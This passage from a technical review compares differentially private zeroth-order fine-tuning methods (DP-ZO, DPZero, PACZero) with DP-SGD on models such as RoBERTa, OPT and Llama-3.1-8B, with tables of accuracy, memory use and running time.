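Zeroth-order training compares much less favourably on full datasets. Tang and colleagues used RoBERTa-base at ε = 3 on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and OPT-13B with LoRA at ε = 1 on SST-2.

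| Task | Examples | DP-ZO | Non-private zeroth-order | DP-SGD | Non-private SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 1,000 | 76.2 | 79.9 | 73.3 | 84.4 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 87.4 | 89.5 |
| SST-2 | 1,000 | 91.2 | 93.7 | 90.3 | 95.6 |
| SST-2 | 66,849 | 93.0 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 96.3 |

With 1,000 examples, DP-ZO beats DP-SGD on both tasks. On QNLI with 10,000 examples, DP-SGD is ahead (80.5% to 79.3%), and on the full dataset it leads by 7.5 points.

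Privacy noise does not explain the 7.5-point gap. On the full QNLI dataset, removing privacy improves zeroth-order training by only 0.1 points, and non-private zeroth-order training hardly improves with a hundred times as much data. A likely reason is that each step estimates only one number, the slope along a random direction, and more examples only make that number more accurate. DP-SGD estimates the whole gradient at each step, so it can make better use of the added accuracy.

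Longer training might therefore help, and with a large dataset it would weaken privacy only slightly. For full-batch steps, the noise on each number is proportional to √T/n. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 104,743 examples would allow about 11,000 times as many steps at the same noise level and the same ε, so computing time would limit training long before privacy did. Tang and colleagues leave the poor use of extra data as an open problem.

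Private zeroth-order methods match DP-SGD mainly in tests on about 1,000 examples, where noise hurts DP-SGD most. Tang and colleagues argue that small datasets are closer to real uses of fine-tuning, and privacy is certainly hard to achieve with so few examples. But earlier work on private first-order fine-tuning used full datasets, such as the roughly 65,000 examples of SST-2. These results favour DP-SGD for someone with that much private data and enough memory for backpropagation.

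### Newer models in 2026

Ertan and colleagues also compared DPZero with non-private zeroth-order training on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,000 examples. On SST-2, DPZero scored 92.9% in a single run at ε = 2, while non-private training averaged 92.4% over three seeds. On SQuAD, the F1 scores were 88.4 with privacy and 89.0 without. Raising ε from 2 to 6 changed each private score by about 0.1 points.

Privacy seems to lower scores very little in this experiment, but the test may not be able to detect the loss. Both tasks are old and fairly easy for such a model. The non-private run also took only 1,000 steps, so it does not show the best score that zeroth-order training can reach. On OPT-6.7B, the same kind of non-private run scored 75.2 on SQuAD, below the 78.5 that Bao and colleagues reported for DPZero at ε = 2. Harder tasks and longer non-private runs would give a better measure of how much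 privacy lowers scores on newer models.

Ertan and colleagues' own method, PACZero, fine-tunes large models using very little information from the training data. It forms 128 overlapping candidate subsets from 1,000 known examples, with each example in half of the subsets, and keeps secret which subset is the training set. At each step, every subset determines a sign, which gives the way to move along the random direction. One version follows the majority sign. After 1,000 steps of full fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 92.8% on SST-2 and 87.8 on SQuAD over three seeds. The training data influenced the model only through the 1,000 signs it followed and the choice of settings and best checkpoint.

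However, these scores are not comparable with differentially private ones. The majority version hides which subset was secret, because its updates are the same whichever subset that was. But the updates still depend on all 1,000 examples, and the guarantee does not limit what an outsider can learn about those examples from the model.

Some recent work still uses much smaller models. *Three Birds, One Stone* (2026) studies private zeroth-order fine-tuning by five devices that communicate over a wireless network, and tests it on OPT-125M with SST-2 and SQuAD. It reports results comparable to non-private training after 8,000 steps at ε = 5. But its δ of 0.01 is very loose, since δ is usually kept far below 1/n.

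### Memory

DPZero needs no more memory than non-private zeroth-order training. Fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on SST-2 used 2,668 MiB with either DPZero or the non-private MeZO, compared with 17,126 MiB for DP-AdamW and 10,496 MiB for DP-LoRA. DP-AdamW therefore used 6.4 times as much memory as DPZero, but processing fewer examples at once reduces the difference. When Bao and colleagues ran DP-AdamW on one example at a time, it used 10.73 GiB, 3.8 times DPZero's 2.81 GiB.

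The memory saving determines which models fit on a given graphics card. On a 24 GiB card, with batches of eight examples from BoolQ, DPZero used 7,866 MiB for OPT-1.3B, 11,602 MiB for OPT-2.7B and 20,548 MiB for OPT-6.7B. AdamW ran out of memory on OPT-1.3B even without differential privacy.

Besides LoRA, first-order training can save memory through ghost clipping, which avoids storing individual gradients, and BitFit, which trains only a model's bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output. Tang and colleagues compared these options on OPT-2.7B in 32-bit precision, with two examples at a time and no checkpointing. The table gives memory in gigabytes for inputs of different lengths, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

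| Method | 128 tokens | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, all parameters | 51.3 | 51.4 | over 80 |
| DP-SGD with ghost clipping | 32.9 | 39.6 | over 80 |
| DP-SGD with LoRA | 11.4 | 18.1 | over 80 |
| DP-SGD with BitFit | 12.2 | 21.3 | over 80 |
| DP-ZO, all parameters | 11.6 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| DP-ZO with LoRA | 10.3 | 11.1 | 15.6 |

For short inputs, ghost clipping cuts DP-SGD's memory use by more than a third, and LoRA removes nearly all of the difference in memory use between DP-SGD and DP-ZO. The model's weights alone take about 10 gigabytes, so DP-ZO can save little more memory than LoRA does. For long inputs, most of the memory goes to activations, which DP-SGD still has to store even with ghost clipping or LoRA.

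The failures at 2,048 tokens may partly reflect older software. If memory for DP-SGD with LoRA had kept growing linearly from the first two measurements, it would have reached only about 45 gigabytes. Memory probably grew faster because the software stored attention matrices, whose size grows with the square of the input length. Newer attention software avoids storing them.

Checkpointing and 16-bit precision also narrow the difference in memory use. Tang and colleagues applied both to all the methods, processing one example at a time, and took 8 gigabytes as a realistic memory limit for a mobile device. DP-SGD on all parameters exceeded the limit, and DP-SGD with LoRA exceeded it at 2,048 tokens. DP-ZO used 6.2 gigabytes at that length.

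With larger hardware, private first-order training is possible at scales where a simple implementation fails. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was privately fine-tuned on 16 processors with 32 gigabytes each, by clipping groups of parameters separately. That approach requires special code for clipping and for communication between processors. Processors running DP-ZO on different examples need to exchange only a random seed and one 16-bit number per step, so existing software for running large models needs few changes.

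### Running time

On RoBERTa-large, a DPZero step took 0.347 seconds and a DP-AdamW step took 2.12 seconds. But DPZero ran for 10,000 steps and DP-AdamW for 1,000, which works out to about 58 minutes for DPZero and 35 minutes for DP-AdamW.

Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing these running times directly, because they depend on the implementation. They also measured software by Xuechen Li, Zhiqi Bu and Da Yu and their respective colleagues, and the results show how much the implementation matters. The results below are for SST-2 at ε = 2, and the totals assume 1,000 steps for every first-order method.

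| Method | Accuracy | Memory (MiB) | Seconds per step | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPZero | 91.8 | 2,668 | 0.347 | 58 |
| DP-AdamW, Li's code | 90.5 | 17,126 | 2.12 | 35 |
| DP-AdamW, Bu's code | 91.1 | 18,372 | 1.55 | 26 |
| DP-AdamW, Yu's code | 92.3 | 21,494 | 2.33 | 39 |
| DP-LoRA, Li's code | 90.2 | 10,496 | 1.05 | 18 |
| DP-LoRA, Yu's code | 91.3 | 11,522 | 0.332 | 6 |

DPZero takes 1.5 to about 10 times as long as each first-order method in the table. The comparison also depends on the fixed step counts, which are not necessarily the smallest that reach a given accuracy.

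Zhang and colleagues meant each private method to be compared with its non-private version in the same software. A private AdamW step takes 70% longer than a non-private one in Li's code and 5.5 times as long in Yu's. DPZero's steps take less than 1% longer than MeZO's, because clipping a number takes almost no time.

The difference in total time is larger in Tang and colleagues' experiments with OPT-13B on SQuAD. In about four hours, they could run either 200 steps of DP-SGD or 10,000 steps of DP-ZO. In their main results, DP-SGD scored 82.1 after 200 steps. DP-ZO matched that score after 75,000 steps, which would take about 30 hours, or about 7.5 times as long. After 10,000 steps, DP-ZO scored 81.4. Running DP-SGD for up to 1,600 steps brought no significant improvement.

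For the same computation, training for more steps narrowed that gap more than using larger batches did. At 10,000 steps, increasing the batch from 16 examples to 128 raised DP-ZO's score by 0.4 points and took eight times the computation. Keeping the batch at 16 and training for 80,000 steps took the same computation and raised the score by 1.2 points.

Zeroth-order training may compare better with first-order training when the first-order method needs several processors. Zhang and colleagues point out that communication between processors then adds to the time spent computing gradients, so DPZero could use fewer processor-hours in total. Their timings do not test this, because they ran every experiment on a single processor.
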